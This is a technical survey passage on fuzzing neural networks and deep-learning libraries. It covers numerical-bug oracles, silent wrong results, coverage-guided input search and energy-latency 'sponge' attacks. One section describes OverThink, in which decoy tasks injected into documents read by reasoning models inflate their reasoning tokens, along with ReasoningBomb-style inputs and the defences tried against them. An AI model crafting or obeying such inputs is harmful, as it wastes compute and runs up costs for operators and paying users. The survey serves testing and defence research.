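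The search first needs oracles, which are checks that detect wrong results. Sharmin and colleagues designed six kinds. One checks for infinity and NaN, and another for impossible values, such as a cosine above 1. The other four compare the result with a more reliable calculation: a rewritten formula, a more stable algorithm, another library's version, or the same operation with more digits. For example, the remainder of 1,933,053,808 divided by 53 is 19, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 35. At this size, the 32-bit format can represent only multiples of 128, so the computer divides 1,933,053,824 instead.

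PyTorch 2.2.1 can miscalculate cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, when a vector is very short. To avoid dividing by a number close to zero, it replaces any vector length below 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁸. In one test, the true length was 9.2 × 10⁻⁹ and the similarity came out as 0.840 instead of 0.910. The result looks normal, and only a comparison with the NumPy library revealed the error.

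A soft assertion is a small classifier for one unstable function. Given the function's input values, it outputs "increase", "decrease" or "no change", depending on which would make the function fail. Its training data come from testing the function in isolation. If the function works on 20 and 30 but fails on 40, the correct outputs are "increase" for 20 and 30 and "no change" for 40. Sharmin and colleagues trained soft assertions for 25 functions. Each is a random forest, reusable in any program that calls the function.

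The search then works as follows:

1. Scan the program for functions with a soft assertion. For each one, start with a random input.
2. Run the program up to the function and give the current values to the soft assertion.
3. If the output is "no change", run the function and check the result with the oracle. Save the input if the result is wrong. Otherwise, start again with a new random input.
4. If the output is "increase" or "decrease", change the program's input accordingly and go back to step 2.

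Step 4 needs the gradient because the program may transform its input before it reaches the function. If g is this earlier part of the program, s is +1 for "increase" and −1 for "decrease", and r is a chosen step size, the change to the input x is

Δx = s · r / g′(x)

Suppose a program multiplies its input by −3 and then applies exp. The input −10 reaches exp as 30, which is too small to cause an overflow, so the soft assertion outputs "increase". With a step size of 30, the fuzzer changes the input by 30 / (−3) = −10. The next inputs, −20 and −30, reach exp as 60 and 90, and exp overflows at 90. The fuzzer also uses the soft assertion's earlier outputs to narrow the search, so if 10 was too low and 100 too high, it tries a value in between.

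Sharmin and colleagues tested the fuzzer on 79 programs with known bugs from GRIST's benchmark and on 15 GitHub projects. They compared it with GRIST, RANUM and three general tools for testing Python programs, and gave each tool up to 30 minutes per program.

| Tool | Known bugs found (of 79) | Average time per known bug | Bugs found in GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Assertion Fuzzer | 79 | 0.6 seconds | 13 |
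| RANUM | 79 | 2.2 seconds | 3 |
| GRIST | 78 | 44.3 seconds | 3 |
| Atheris | 25 | 0.3 seconds | 3 |
| PyFuzz | 24 | 5.5 seconds | 3 |
| Hypothesis | 23 | 5.9 seconds | 3 |

RANUM did equally well on the known bugs, so the Soft Assertion Fuzzer's larger lead on the GitHub projects probably comes mostly from its wider range of functions and oracles. Its guidance seems to help too, since it found an overflow in exp that GRIST and RANUM missed, although both cover that function. The project's developers had confirmed one of the 13 bugs when the paper appeared.

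The soft assertions are not very accurate, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.67 on 14-by-14 matrices. This is less of a problem because the oracle checks every failure they predict. Soft assertions trained on 3-by-3 matrices led to the same 13 bugs, but more slowly.

One of the 13 was in TumorScope, a network that detects tumours in brain scans. It gave several scans with tumours a score of about 0.499, just low enough to count as "no tumour". Sharmin and colleagues attributed this to the method used to choose the random starting weights, which left many neurons with an output of zero. With another method, the network gave these scans scores of about 0.75 to 0.97. Starting weights only matter during training, so the higher scores must come from a newly trained network. The nearly identical earlier scores suggest that the first network had learned very little.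 This may be a failed training run rather than a numerical error in prediction, but a check for infinity and NaN would have missed both.

### Fuzzing deep-learning libraries

The Soft Assertion Fuzzer looks for data that breaks a particular program. Other fuzzers test the libraries that such programs use, so they have to choose which function to call, what types of argument to give it, and the shape of each tensor (the array of numbers these functions work on). *Your Fix Is My Exploit* (2025) divides these into model-level fuzzers, which run whole networks and so test many functions together, and API-level fuzzers, which write a test program for each function. FreeFuzz, an early API-level fuzzer from *Free Lunch for Testing* (2022), records function calls from documentation, developers' tests and existing models, then mutates their arguments.

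A general fuzzer such as libFuzzer produces only strings of bytes. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025), Qin, Naziri and colleagues had a language model write, for each library function, a small program that turns these bytes into valid arguments. In their example, the first byte is 19, and dividing it by 12, the number of available data types, leaves a remainder of 7, which stands for 32-bit floating-point numbers. The second byte is 10, and dividing it by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the tensor has two dimensions. The following bytes set its shape to 3 × 4 and fill in the 12 numbers. If a mutation changes the 10 to an 11, the tensor gains a third dimension.

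The tool FlashFuzz found 42 new bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow. In 14 of them, a function behaved differently on the CPU and the GPU. Most of the others were crashes. One PyTorch function hung when called to list every group of ten that can be formed from 11 numbers with repetition. There are only 184,756 such groups, but the function first built all 11¹⁰ ordered sequences, about 26 billion.

The number of new bugs a fuzzer finds doesn't show how many it misses. Shiri Harzevili, Pham and Wang (2023), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers*, therefore collected 627 known bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow and ran FreeFuzz and two other fuzzers, DeepREL and DocTer, on the affected versions. Only 257 of the bugs were in functions that the fuzzers could test, and the fuzzers found 22 of those.

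Shiri Harzevili and colleagues listed the reasons once for DocTer and once for the other two fuzzers together, so the same bug can count twice:

| Reason for missing the bug | Count |
|---|---|
| The fuzzer could have generated the input but happened not to | 119 |
| The bug needed a chain of calls or a context the fuzzer couldn't create | 100 |
| The fuzzer had no oracle for the wrong behaviour | 98 |
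| The bug needed an unusual value, such as a very large integer | 46 |
| Other | 4 |

A simple generator of extreme values and unusual data types narrowed some of these gaps, helping FreeFuzz and DeepREL find 12 more bugs each and DocTer 14 more. The benchmark excludes bugs that the three fuzzers had reported, so it measures how well they find bugs that other people found. This is a harder test than counting every bug they find.

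More recently, Zhang and colleagues compared TransFuzz, their tool that learns from old bug reports, with six other fuzzers. On PyTorch 2.6, TransFuzz found 25 crashes and five of the others found between zero and eight each. The sixth, Pathfinder, only worked with PyTorch 2.2, where it found 24 crashes and TransFuzz found 22. However, Zhang and colleagues built the comparison around functions in which TransFuzz had already found bugs. The results show that the other fuzzers missed many of these bugs, but not how the tools would compare on functions chosen independently.

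### Wrong results that look normal

Checking for invalid numbers catches many bugs that never cause a crash. In *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries*, Duan, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) tested 7,718 functions in 12 libraries and reported 74 problems. Only 11 were crashes, and the other 63 were unexpected infinities or NaNs. Developers had confirmed 43 of the 74 by August 2026.

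One of these bugs affected a Bessel function called i0. For an input of 713, the correct result is about 6.7 × 10³⁰⁷, which fits into a 64-bit floating-point number, but SciPy returned infinity. The code probably calculates exp(713), which is too large, before dividing it by something that would bring it back into range. Duan and colleagues found the same kind of fault in six other libraries. Comparing the libraries with one another would not reveal the fault if they all return infinity.

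Comparing a CPU with a GPU has the same weakness. It would have missed 30 of the 31 silent bugs that Zhang and colleagues found in PyTorch, because both processors usually gave the same wrong result. More specific oracles can catch such bugs but also raise more false alarms. About 29% of the silent bugs that TransFuzz reported were not bugs. In one case that a later check filtered out, the language model had taken the rule that swapping two numbers doesn't change their product and wrongly applied it to the remainder from division.

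Memory errors can also be silent. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) searched PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle for them and found 13 new bugs, most of which were silent.

An input's size alone can also cause a wrong result. Niimi (2026), in *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range*, examined a PyTorch function that multiplies many pairs of matrices at once. On Apple GPUs, it can return wrong results without warning when a tensor has more than 2³² numbers, or about 4.3 billion. In some cases, the position in the tensor wraps around to the start, so the function uses the first matrix again where it should use the 65,537th. The gradients can be wrong even when the function's output is correct, so a model could train on wrong gradients without producing a NaN.

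In a sentiment classifier, one oversized batch corrupted a third of the outputs. Overall accuracy fell by only 7 percentage points, but on the affected texts the classifier missed nearly every example of two of its three classes. The same tests on an Nvidia GPU gave correct results, so comparing processors would reveal this bug if the tensors were large enough. Most fuzzers keep tensors small so that they can run many tests. FlashFuzz limits each dimension to fewer than 16 entries, whereas a tensor with 2³² numbers in 32-bit format takes about 17 gigabytes.

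## Inputs that make a trained network expensive to run

A trained network may process millions of inputs, so the amount of computation each one takes matters. For many networks, this amount hardly varies. A layer that connects n inputs to m neurons performs n × m multiplications whatever the values are. A digit classifier with 784 pixels, one layer of 100 neurons and 10 outputs performs 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 multiplications, whether the image shows a digit or is blank. On ordinary hardware, multiplying by zero usually takes as long as multiplying by any other number. Larger images would take more computation, but most systems crop or rescale them to a fixed size first. If a fuzzer searched for the slowest image, the differences in running time it found would mostly be measurement noise.

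Some designs save computation on easy inputs, and their cost therefore depends on the input.

### Three designs with variable cost

Some chips skip multiplications by zero, which are common because many neurons output exactly zero. The energy for an input x is then roughly

c(x) = c₀ + k · d(x)

where d(x) is the activation density, the share of activations that are not zero. The constant c₀ is the energy that every input needs, and k is the extra energy if no activation is zero.

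A network with early exits has small classifiers attached at several depths. It stops at the first one whose confidence exceeds a threshold. If bᵢ is the cost of the i-th block of layers and k(x) is the exit that the input takes, the cost is

c(x) = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_k(x)

A language model generates its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The network runs again for each new token until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. A simple cost formula is

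c(x) = p · n(x) + q · L(x), with L(x) = min(S(x), L_max)

where n(x) is the number of input tokens, S(x) is the length at which the end token would appear, and L_max is the limit. The formula treats every output token as equally expensive, although later ones cost somewhat more because the model has more text to process.

Suppose a translation model takes 1 millisecond to read a token and 40 to generate one. A 20-token sentence with a 22-token translation takes 20 + 880 = 900 milliseconds. If a small change to the sentence keeps the model from generating the end token, and the output limit is 512 tokens, the translation takes 20 + 20,480 = 20,500 milliseconds, about 23 times as long for an input of the same length.

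Feng, Han and colleagues (2022), in *LLMEffiChecker*, inserted a single character into a German sentence and increased the time a public model took to translate it into English from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds.

### Sponge examples

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) began the search for such inputs in *Sponge Examples*, named for how the inputs soak up energy and time. Their main method is an evolutionary version of the fuzzing loop that starts with a pool of random texts or images. Each round keeps the 10% that take the most energy or time and combines pairs of them, for example by joining the left part of one text to the right part of another. It then mutates some of the words or pixels. When the search has access to the network's internals, it estimates the number of operations instead of measuring energy or time.

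For images, they also used a gradient-based search that increases the size of the activations in all layers, which tends to leave fewer of them at zero. The number of non-zero activations is a poor target for this search because most tiny changes to the image don't affect it, so it has no useful gradient.

Shumailov and colleagues measured the results on an Intel processor, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) and a simulated chip that skips zeros. The table gives the GPU results for several language tasks, as multiples of the results for natural text of the same size.

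| Task | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.06 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| Finding what a pronoun refers to | 13.50 | 26.64 | 20.56 |
| Translating English to French | 2.72 | 4.32 | 3.89 |
| Translating English to German (2016 model) | 1.55 | 27.84 | 24.18 |
| Translating English to Russian | 2.76 | 26.43 | 22.85 |

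Part of the increase comes from the way these systems split text into tokens. Common words become one token each, but rare or misspelt ones break into several. In the paper's example, the 16-letter word "athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, or seven with a single typing error. Random text takes more computation for the same reason. In translation, the search also found inputs with very long outputs, which probably account for most of the gap between random text and sponge examples in the German and Russian rows.

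The search also worked on Microsoft's Azure translation service, where Shumailov and colleagues could observe only the response time. Inputs of 50 characters raised it from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The increase was 6,000-fold in large part because the initial response time was so short. Slow inputs often became fast when sent again, which made the search difficult. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that the service was storing earlier answers.

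Sponge examples lose much of their effect on models other than the one they were made for. Those made for one translation model took 26 to 43 times as much time or energy as natural text on that model, but only 1.6 to 3.3 times as much on three others.

For image classifiers, the best sponge examples used only about 1–3% more energy than natural images, even on the simulated chip. On ResNet-18, natural images already used 87% of the energy they would have needed without any skipping, so no image could have raised the energy by more than about 15%. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) later achieved similar increases in density with simpler images that took a fraction of the computing time to make. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) extends the search to spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses and use energy mainly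 when they fire.

### Keeping a network from stopping

Early exits leave much more room to increase computation. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) first tried existing methods for making classifiers give wrong answers. These often made the networks stop even sooner, because an early exit checks only confidence and a network can be confident in a wrong answer. They therefore used the gradient to find tiny changes to an image that make every exit assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes.

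They measured how well a network used its exits on a scale from 0, if it never stopped early, to nearly 1, if it almost always stopped very early. Across three networks and two image collections, the scores were between 0.39 and 0.89 on normal images and at most 0.06 on altered ones. In one test, a small device ran the first part of a network and sent an image to a remote server only if the first exit was not confident enough. It normally sent 5% of the images in one collection, and the average delay was 0.5 milliseconds. With the altered images, it sent 96%, and the delay rose to about 11 milliseconds.

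The altered images usually caused wrong answers too, but the slowdown didn't depend on them. A version of the search that also favoured the correct class left one network with 81% accuracy, compared with 89% on unaltered images, and still disabled nearly all of its early exits. A test that checks only for wrong answers would miss most of these slow runs.

For models that generate text, the search looks for inputs that delay the end token. *NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) does this for image-captioning models. It lowers the probability of the end token, and also of the words in the current caption to push the model towards a different one. Lowering only the end token's probability isn't always enough, because each token depends on the ones before it, and a caption that reads as complete is likely to end. Changes to the image too small for people to notice increased the number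 of generation steps by up to 484% and GPU time by up to 290%. The time probably rose less because the model still analyses the image only once.

Feng and colleagues applied the same idea to text. When they had no access to a model's internals, they removed each token from the input in turn to see which removal changed the output length most, then mutated that token. When they had access to the gradient, replacing a single token increased the average number of generation steps by between 25% and 2,698% on six translation systems. Four tools designed to find wrong translations never increased it by more than about 19% with changes of the same size. Because the increase varied so much among the six systems, a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

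### Reasoning models

Reasoning models generate many intermediate steps before they answer, and the user often pays for these tokens without seeing them. The output can be needlessly long even when nobody has searched for an input that makes it long. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reasoning models can produce outputs tens or hundreds of times longer than other models on trivial problems, with little gain in accuracy. As the reasoning gets longer, accuracy often rises at first and then falls.

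Questions that lack necessary information are a common cause of long outputs from reasoning models. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that these models generated two to four times as many tokens on such questions as on well-defined ones. They often identified the gap early but kept reasoning. Models without a reasoning phase gave short answers and usually pointed out the problem.

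*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measures the waste by finding the earliest point in the reasoning from which the correct answer can be recovered. Models that reason about images continued for an average of 5 to 15 steps after that point, depending on the model. The model with the lowest average had been trained to adjust its effort to the question's difficulty. Language-only models also continued long after this point, especially in mathematics.

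*OckBench* (2025) found that models also often reason at length on problems they rarely solve, so some of the runs that use the most tokens end in a wrong answer. A small model with a low price per token can cost more to use than a larger one that needs fewer tokens.

Deliberate searches produce much larger increases. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) comes closest to ordinary fuzzing. Its evolutionary search uses only the model's output and favours short inputs that produce long outputs. In *ReasoningBomb* (2026), inputs of 181 tokens produced outputs of about 18,800 tokens, averaged over ten models, which is about 104 times the input length. Inputs of 375 tokens produced outputs nearly as long, at about 17,600 tokens, but the ratio was only 47.

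In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) studied models that read web pages or other documents to answer a question. They added an unrelated task to the document and searched for versions that made the model reason at length but still answer correctly. Output length varies from run to run, so they ran each version several times and averaged the logarithms of the token counts, which reduces the influence of a single unusually long run.

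Under attack, OpenAI's o1 model went from 160 reasoning tokens per question to about 7,400 on one set of questions, a 46-fold increase. On another set, it went from 570 to about 7,200, a 13-fold increase. Every answer on the first set remained correct.

Newer models are still vulnerable. In the 2026 version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 from early 2025. The attack's effect also depends on the setting. When Kumar and colleagues tried the *ReasoningBomb* method on o1 with their own questions, it increased reasoning by less than 20%.

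### Defences and what they cost

Some defences try to reduce the extra computation that attack inputs cause. Hong and colleagues trained early-exit networks on altered images, which raised the exit score under attack from 0.01 to between 0.32 and 0.44. But accuracy on normal images fell from 89% to about 72%. Most of these networks also used their early exits less on normal images, so the exits saved less computation.

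Kumar and colleagues tested defences that clean up a document before the reasoning model reads it. Having another model rewrite the text limited the increase in reasoning to 1.5 times or less, but accuracy fell to 40–50%, compared with 60% when there was no attack or defence. Three commercial and open-source detectors for malicious instructions flagged none of the altered documents.

All these results come from tests, so a better search could still find a more expensive input. An enforced limit is different. If the program accepts at most n_max input tokens and stops after L_max output tokens, the cost formula gives

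c(x) ≤ p · n_max + q · L_max

for every allowed input, including those that nobody has tried. Early-exit networks have a limit of this kind built in, since no input can use more than the full depth of the network.

A limit learned in training does not guarantee that a model will stop. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes teaching a language model to end its reasoning after 30,000 tokens, a limit chosen because 20,000 lowered its benchmark scores. The model usually stops as trained, but only a check in the surrounding program can ensure that it does. An effort setting, which tells a model roughly how much to reason, has the same weakness.

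It is hard to choose the size of an enforced limit. Feng and colleagues examined the configuration files of 20,543 public models and found length limits from 8 to 16,896 tokens, most of them above 300. They also measured 9.6 million Russian sentences translated from Chinese in United Nations documents. Half were at least 42 tokens long, a tenth were at least 90, and the longest had 180. A limit of 42 would therefore cut off about half of these translations. At 40 milliseconds per token, a limit of 180 would hold generation to 7.2 seconds, compared with 20.5 seconds for a limit of 512. It would cut off none of these translations, but a new document could contain a longer sentence.

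Captions are harder to limit because the right length is less clear. Chen and colleagues show a training image with two human-written captions, one two words long and the other sixteen.

A reasoning model gives its answer last, so it can reach its token limit before answering at all. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) gives an example in which a model reasoned correctly about a mathematics problem, then kept rechecking its work until it hit the limit. The user may still have to pay for the tokens.

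Shumailov and colleagues propose measuring the time or energy that natural inputs need, setting a cut-off above that level, and returning an error for any input that exceeds it. This protects a phone's battery or a shared server well, provided the limit covers all the work. If the limit applies to each answer separately, a program that can call the model repeatedly can still use any amount of time or energy in total. A limit on tokens also does not bound the waiting time on a busy machine.

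An error message is of little use to a self-driving car that must detect what is ahead. Shumailov and colleagues argue that such a system has to be fast enough for the worst case or have a safe fallback, such as slowing to a stop in its lane and alerting the driver. If it has a fallback, testers also need to check that fallback and how often ordinary inputs trigger it.

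## Fuzzing neural networks for wrong outputs

Most fuzzing of neural networks looks for wrong outputs. An ordinary program can reject a malformed input, but a network accepts any array of numbers of the right shape and returns an answer. The tester therefore has to decide which altered inputs are fair tests and what the correct output is for each.

Fuzzers for image classifiers follow the usual loop with a few changes. They start from seeds that the network classifies correctly, because a misclassified image is already a known failure. A mutation might add noise, change the brightness or rotate the image slightly. If the result lies outside the allowed bounds, the fuzzer moves it back inside, so a pixel value of 260 becomes 255, the highest value in an ordinary image. The fuzzer saves any input with a wrong output as a failure, and keeps an input as a new seed if the network's activations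 are new by the chosen coverage criterion.

### Three kinds of oracle

The most common oracle is the assumption that a harmless change to an input doesn't change its correct label. A slightly darker photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, so any other label is a failure. This requires only one network and a labelled seed, but the tester has to be right that the change is harmless, since rotating an image of a 6 far enough makes 9 the correct label.

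Another oracle compares several networks trained for the same task. If two driving networks steer left and a third steers right, at least one of them is probably wrong. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls such a comparison a pseudo-oracle, because it stands in for a missing reference answer. The seeds don't need labels. However, like comparisons between libraries, this method misses errors that all the networks share, and a disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong.

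A tester can also write down a formal requirement, with one condition on the input and one on the output. Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, use requirements of this form:

if l ≤ x ≤ u, then f_c\*(x) − f_c(x) > 0 for every other class c

The bounds l and u give the lowest and highest allowed value of each pixel, f_c(x) is the network's score for class c, and c\* is the class of the original image. The requirement is that the classifier's safety margin stay positive for every image within the bounds. The same file can go to a verifier, a program that tries to prove the requirement. The requirement makes precise the assumption that every image within the bounds belongs to the original class, but that assumption may be false.

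### A random step and a gradient step

A small example shows how much the choice of mutation matters. Suppose a classifier has two inputs and computes the score

m(x) = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.7

The network outputs class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. The seed (0.6, 0.4) belongs to class A and has a score of 0.5. The tester allows each input to change by at most 0.1.

A random mutation might lower x₁ by 0.05 and raise x₂ by 0.02. The new input (0.55, 0.42) has a score of 0.24, so the output is still A. If the fuzzer draws both changes uniformly from the allowed range, one mutation in 24 changes the label.

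The gradient of the score is (4, −3), so within these limits the score falls fastest if x₁ drops by the full 0.1 and x₂ rises by the same amount. This single step gives (0.5, 0.5), with a score of −0.2, and changes the output to B.

The advantage of a gradient step over a random change grows with the number of input values. Suppose all 784 pixels of a digit image have weights of the same size w, and each pixel can change by ε. A gradient step moves every pixel in the harmful direction and changes the score by 784εw. If each pixel instead moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is √784 · εw, or 28εw.

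In a linear classifier, the gradient step reaches the lowest score within the bounds. If the score had stayed positive there, no allowed input could have changed the label. The gradient of a real network varies from point to point, so attackers usually take many small steps:

x ← clip(x + η · sign(g))

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, η is the step size, and "clip" moves the result back within the bounds. This method, called projected gradient descent (PGD), can get stuck before it reaches the worst input within the bounds. Its inventors designed it as an attack, but *RobOT* (2021) lists it among the attacks that testers also use to generate test inputs.

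### DeepXplore, TensorFuzz and DeepHunter

The first well-known tool of this kind followed the gradient instead of mutating at random. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, took several networks for the same task and a seed that all of them put in the same class c. The tool picks one network, j, at random and changes the seed to increase

Σ Fₖ(x) − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x) + λ₂ · aₙ(x)

The sum covers all the other networks, and Fₖ(x) is the probability that network k gives to class c. Raising the first part and lowering the second moves network j's prediction away from the others'. The last part, aₙ(x), is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet, so increasing it raises neuron coverage. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these goals.

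DeepXplore also restricts the changes it makes. One restriction on photographs lets it only make the whole image lighter or darker. On Android apps, it can add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components but not remove any, so that the app keeps working.

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks with 2,000 seeds each and found between 789 and 2,000 inputs per network on which the networks disagreed. One driving network correctly turned left on a road photograph but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a darker version of it.

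In three comparisons on handwritten digits, the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements by 10–14%. The inputs it produced were further from their seeds, which Pei and colleagues took as a sign of greater diversity. But two images can both be far from a seed and still resemble each other.

The method also needs networks that differ enough. DeepXplore found no disagreement in 1,000 steps between two copies of a small digit classifier whose training sets differed by one image out of 60,000. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, it found a disagreement in 257 steps on average.

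TensorFuzz (2018) is closer to an ordinary fuzzer. It adds random noise to an image and records the activations from one or more layers, often only the last ones. If these activations are farther than a chosen threshold from the nearest set recorded earlier, it keeps the image as a seed. The method works with many network designs because it doesn't treat neurons one by one.

TensorFuzz's oracle depends on the task. In one experiment, Odena and Goodfellow compared a digit classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a copy that used 16-bit numbers. The two gave the same answers on all 10,000 test images. With a limit on how far each pixel could change, TensorFuzz found disagreements for 70% of the seeds, while random search with the same number of mutations found none.

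*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) uses more varied mutations than noise alone. It can change an image's contrast, brightness, blur or noise, and it can also shift, scale, shear or rotate the image. A chain of mutations can include only one shift, scale, shear or rotation, because several could make the image unrecognisable. For the other mutations, DeepHunter limits the total change. If only a small share of the pixels has changed, those pixels can take any value. Otherwise, every pixel has to stay within a set distance of its earlier value.

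DeepHunter groups seeds into batches and becomes less likely to choose a batch each time it uses that batch, down to a minimum probability. Xie and colleagues ran it for 24 hours on each of seven networks with each of six coverage criteria. It found between 19,500 and 54,200 failing inputs across the seven networks, depending on the criterion.

On ResNet-20, a classifier of small photographs, the search guided by neuron coverage found no failures. After 24 batches, no mutation activated a new neuron, so the fuzzer stopped adding seeds. Every later test was therefore only one mutation away from an existing seed, and under DeepHunter's strict limits a single mutation rarely caused an error. Searches guided by the other five criteria kept adding seeds, and each found at least 6,100 failures on the same network. But Xie and colleagues didn't compare any of the criteria with an unguided search,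 so their experiment doesn't show how much coverage helped overall.

### Gradient attacks and coverage-guided search

If a tester has access to the weights and wants small changes that cause wrong labels, a gradient attack is usually the better place to start. It follows the score that decides the label, whereas a neuron activating for the first time gives little indication of whether the label is about to change. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) observe in *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* that, given enough time, repeated gradient steps easily produce many wrong answers with probabilities close to 1.

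However, gradient-based search doesn't always find the most failures. Wang and colleagues compared their fuzzer, CLOVER, with the coverage-guided tool ADAPT and with RobOT, which searches for inputs with a high loss. On ordinarily trained networks, CLOVER generated 2.5 times as many failing inputs as ADAPT and 3.6 times as many as RobOT, so ADAPT generated about 1.4 times as many as RobOT.

Some failures also give gradient search no obvious quantity to optimize. Odena and Goodfellow pointed out that there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to NaN, although GRIST and RANUM later got around this. Gradients are also of no direct use if the tester can only see the final label, or if the input consists of separate symbols such as letters. Random choices are less wasteful for fog or rotation, which have only a few adjustable settings, than for 784 pixels.

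Many tools combine the two approaches. DeepXplore uses gradients to raise coverage. Zhang and Sui's fuzzer uses a gradient step for about half of its mutations, and random noise and steps towards the bounds for the rest.

### Faster search and better use of seeds

Zhang and Sui's fuzzer, from June 2026, speeds up the fuzzing loop by testing many inputs at once. A graphics processor can run a batch of images through a network in nearly the same time as a single image. Earlier fuzzers made little use of this or handled mutation and feedback one input at a time. Zhang and Sui turned the whole loop into operations on large arrays, in which each row holds one image with its own bounds and requirement. Pixels with wider bounds get larger mutations.

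They tested six networks on more than 400 requirements. As a baseline, they used their own DeepHunter-style fuzzer, which processed one input at a time.

| Images | Inputs per second, one at a time | Inputs per second, in batches | Violations, one at a time | Violations, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 80 | 418 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 15 | 524 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
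| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 11 | 431 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

The batch version was up to 40 times as fast and found up to four times as many violations. It had 60 seconds for all of a network's requirements, while the other version had 60 seconds for each one. Almost all of the gain came from batching, since giving each pixel its own step size added only 2–9% more violations.

Each failing input counts as a violation, so one weakness can produce thousands of them. The traffic-sign networks had about 44 requirements between them, so the batch version found about 1,700 violations per requirement. It also puts failing inputs back among the seeds and makes them ten times as likely to be chosen as inputs that only increased coverage, which favours further failures of the same kind. The number of requirements with at least one violation would be a better measure of the benefit of the extra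 speed. The batch version's lead also shrinks with time, falling on TinyImageNet from about 25,000 violations after one minute to about 16,000 after an hour.

A faster fuzzer can still spend most of its time on a few seeds. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) measured how many seeds led to at least one failure. It tested every combination of three rules for choosing seeds, seven coverage criteria and four image collections, and ran each of the 84 setups for 15,000 rounds.

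| Rule for choosing seeds | Seeds that led to a failure |
|---|---|
| FuzzInsight | 77.58% |
| DeepHunter | 64.61% |
| TensorFuzz | 6.99% |

TensorFuzz chooses among the five newest inputs and one random one, so it mostly mutates descendants of the same few images. It never selected about 90% of the seeds. DeepHunter makes an input less likely to be chosen after each use, but it counts every mutated version separately, so one original image can still take up much of the search. FuzzInsight counts all mutations of an original image together and moves on to another image after about 100.

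FuzzInsight's advantage over DeepHunter varied by dataset. Its rule used up to 99.4% of the seeds on CIFAR-100, but on photographs of house numbers the two rules used nearly equal shares, 48.8% and 48.1%.

The choice of coverage criterion made little difference to how useful the failures were for retraining, but the fastest criterion took about two hours on average and the slowest more than two days.

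### Invalid and unnatural inputs

A failure means little if the image no longer shows anything recognisable. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the possible labels. A picture of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, even though the classifier will still name an animal. A valid input can look unrealistic, as when a heavily edited photograph of a dog looks artificial but still clearly shows a dog.

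Riccio and Tonella examined five test generators, including DeepXplore, using 220 human assessors and two automatic validators. The validators classified 84% of the generated inputs as valid. But a mutation can change the correct label and still produce a valid input. If a mutation turns a 3 into a clear 8 and the network outputs "8", the oracle reports a failure even though the network is right.

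Both validators use a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that an input is invalid. The validators' results matched human judgements on 78% of the inputs. They did poorly on detailed photographs, and also on simple images that looked unlike the training data but that people could still recognise. The second weakness is serious because testers want to find unusual but valid inputs. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) reports much better results from combining several measures and having people label selected examples.

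For some tasks, a tester can write a rule instead of using human judges. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) excluded roads with curves tighter than the design guidelines allow when testing a driving network, but used human judges for handwritten digits.

Tight limits on pixel changes keep most inputs valid but confine the search to images very close to the seeds. Riccio and Tonella note that the resulting failures may matter more for security than for ordinary use, since such precise changes rarely occur in the real world. Vekariya and colleagues therefore dropped the limits and used fog, rain, blur and changes in lighting, which alter the whole image. These tests are more relevant to a car's camera, but it is harder to be sure that every label is still correct.

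### Retraining on the failures

Failing inputs can also serve as training data. Pei and colleagues added 100 of DeepXplore's inputs to the training data of three digit classifiers and labelled them by majority vote among the networks. This improved accuracy by 1–3 percentage points more than adding the same number of random images or images from a gradient attack. Voting avoids the need to label the inputs by hand, but it adds a wrong label to the training data whenever most of the networks are wrong.

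Vekariya and colleagues report a far larger gain. Retraining raised their networks' average accuracy on the failing inputs from 2.82% to 80.36%. The first figure was bound to be close to zero, since the fuzzer had collected these inputs because the networks got them wrong.

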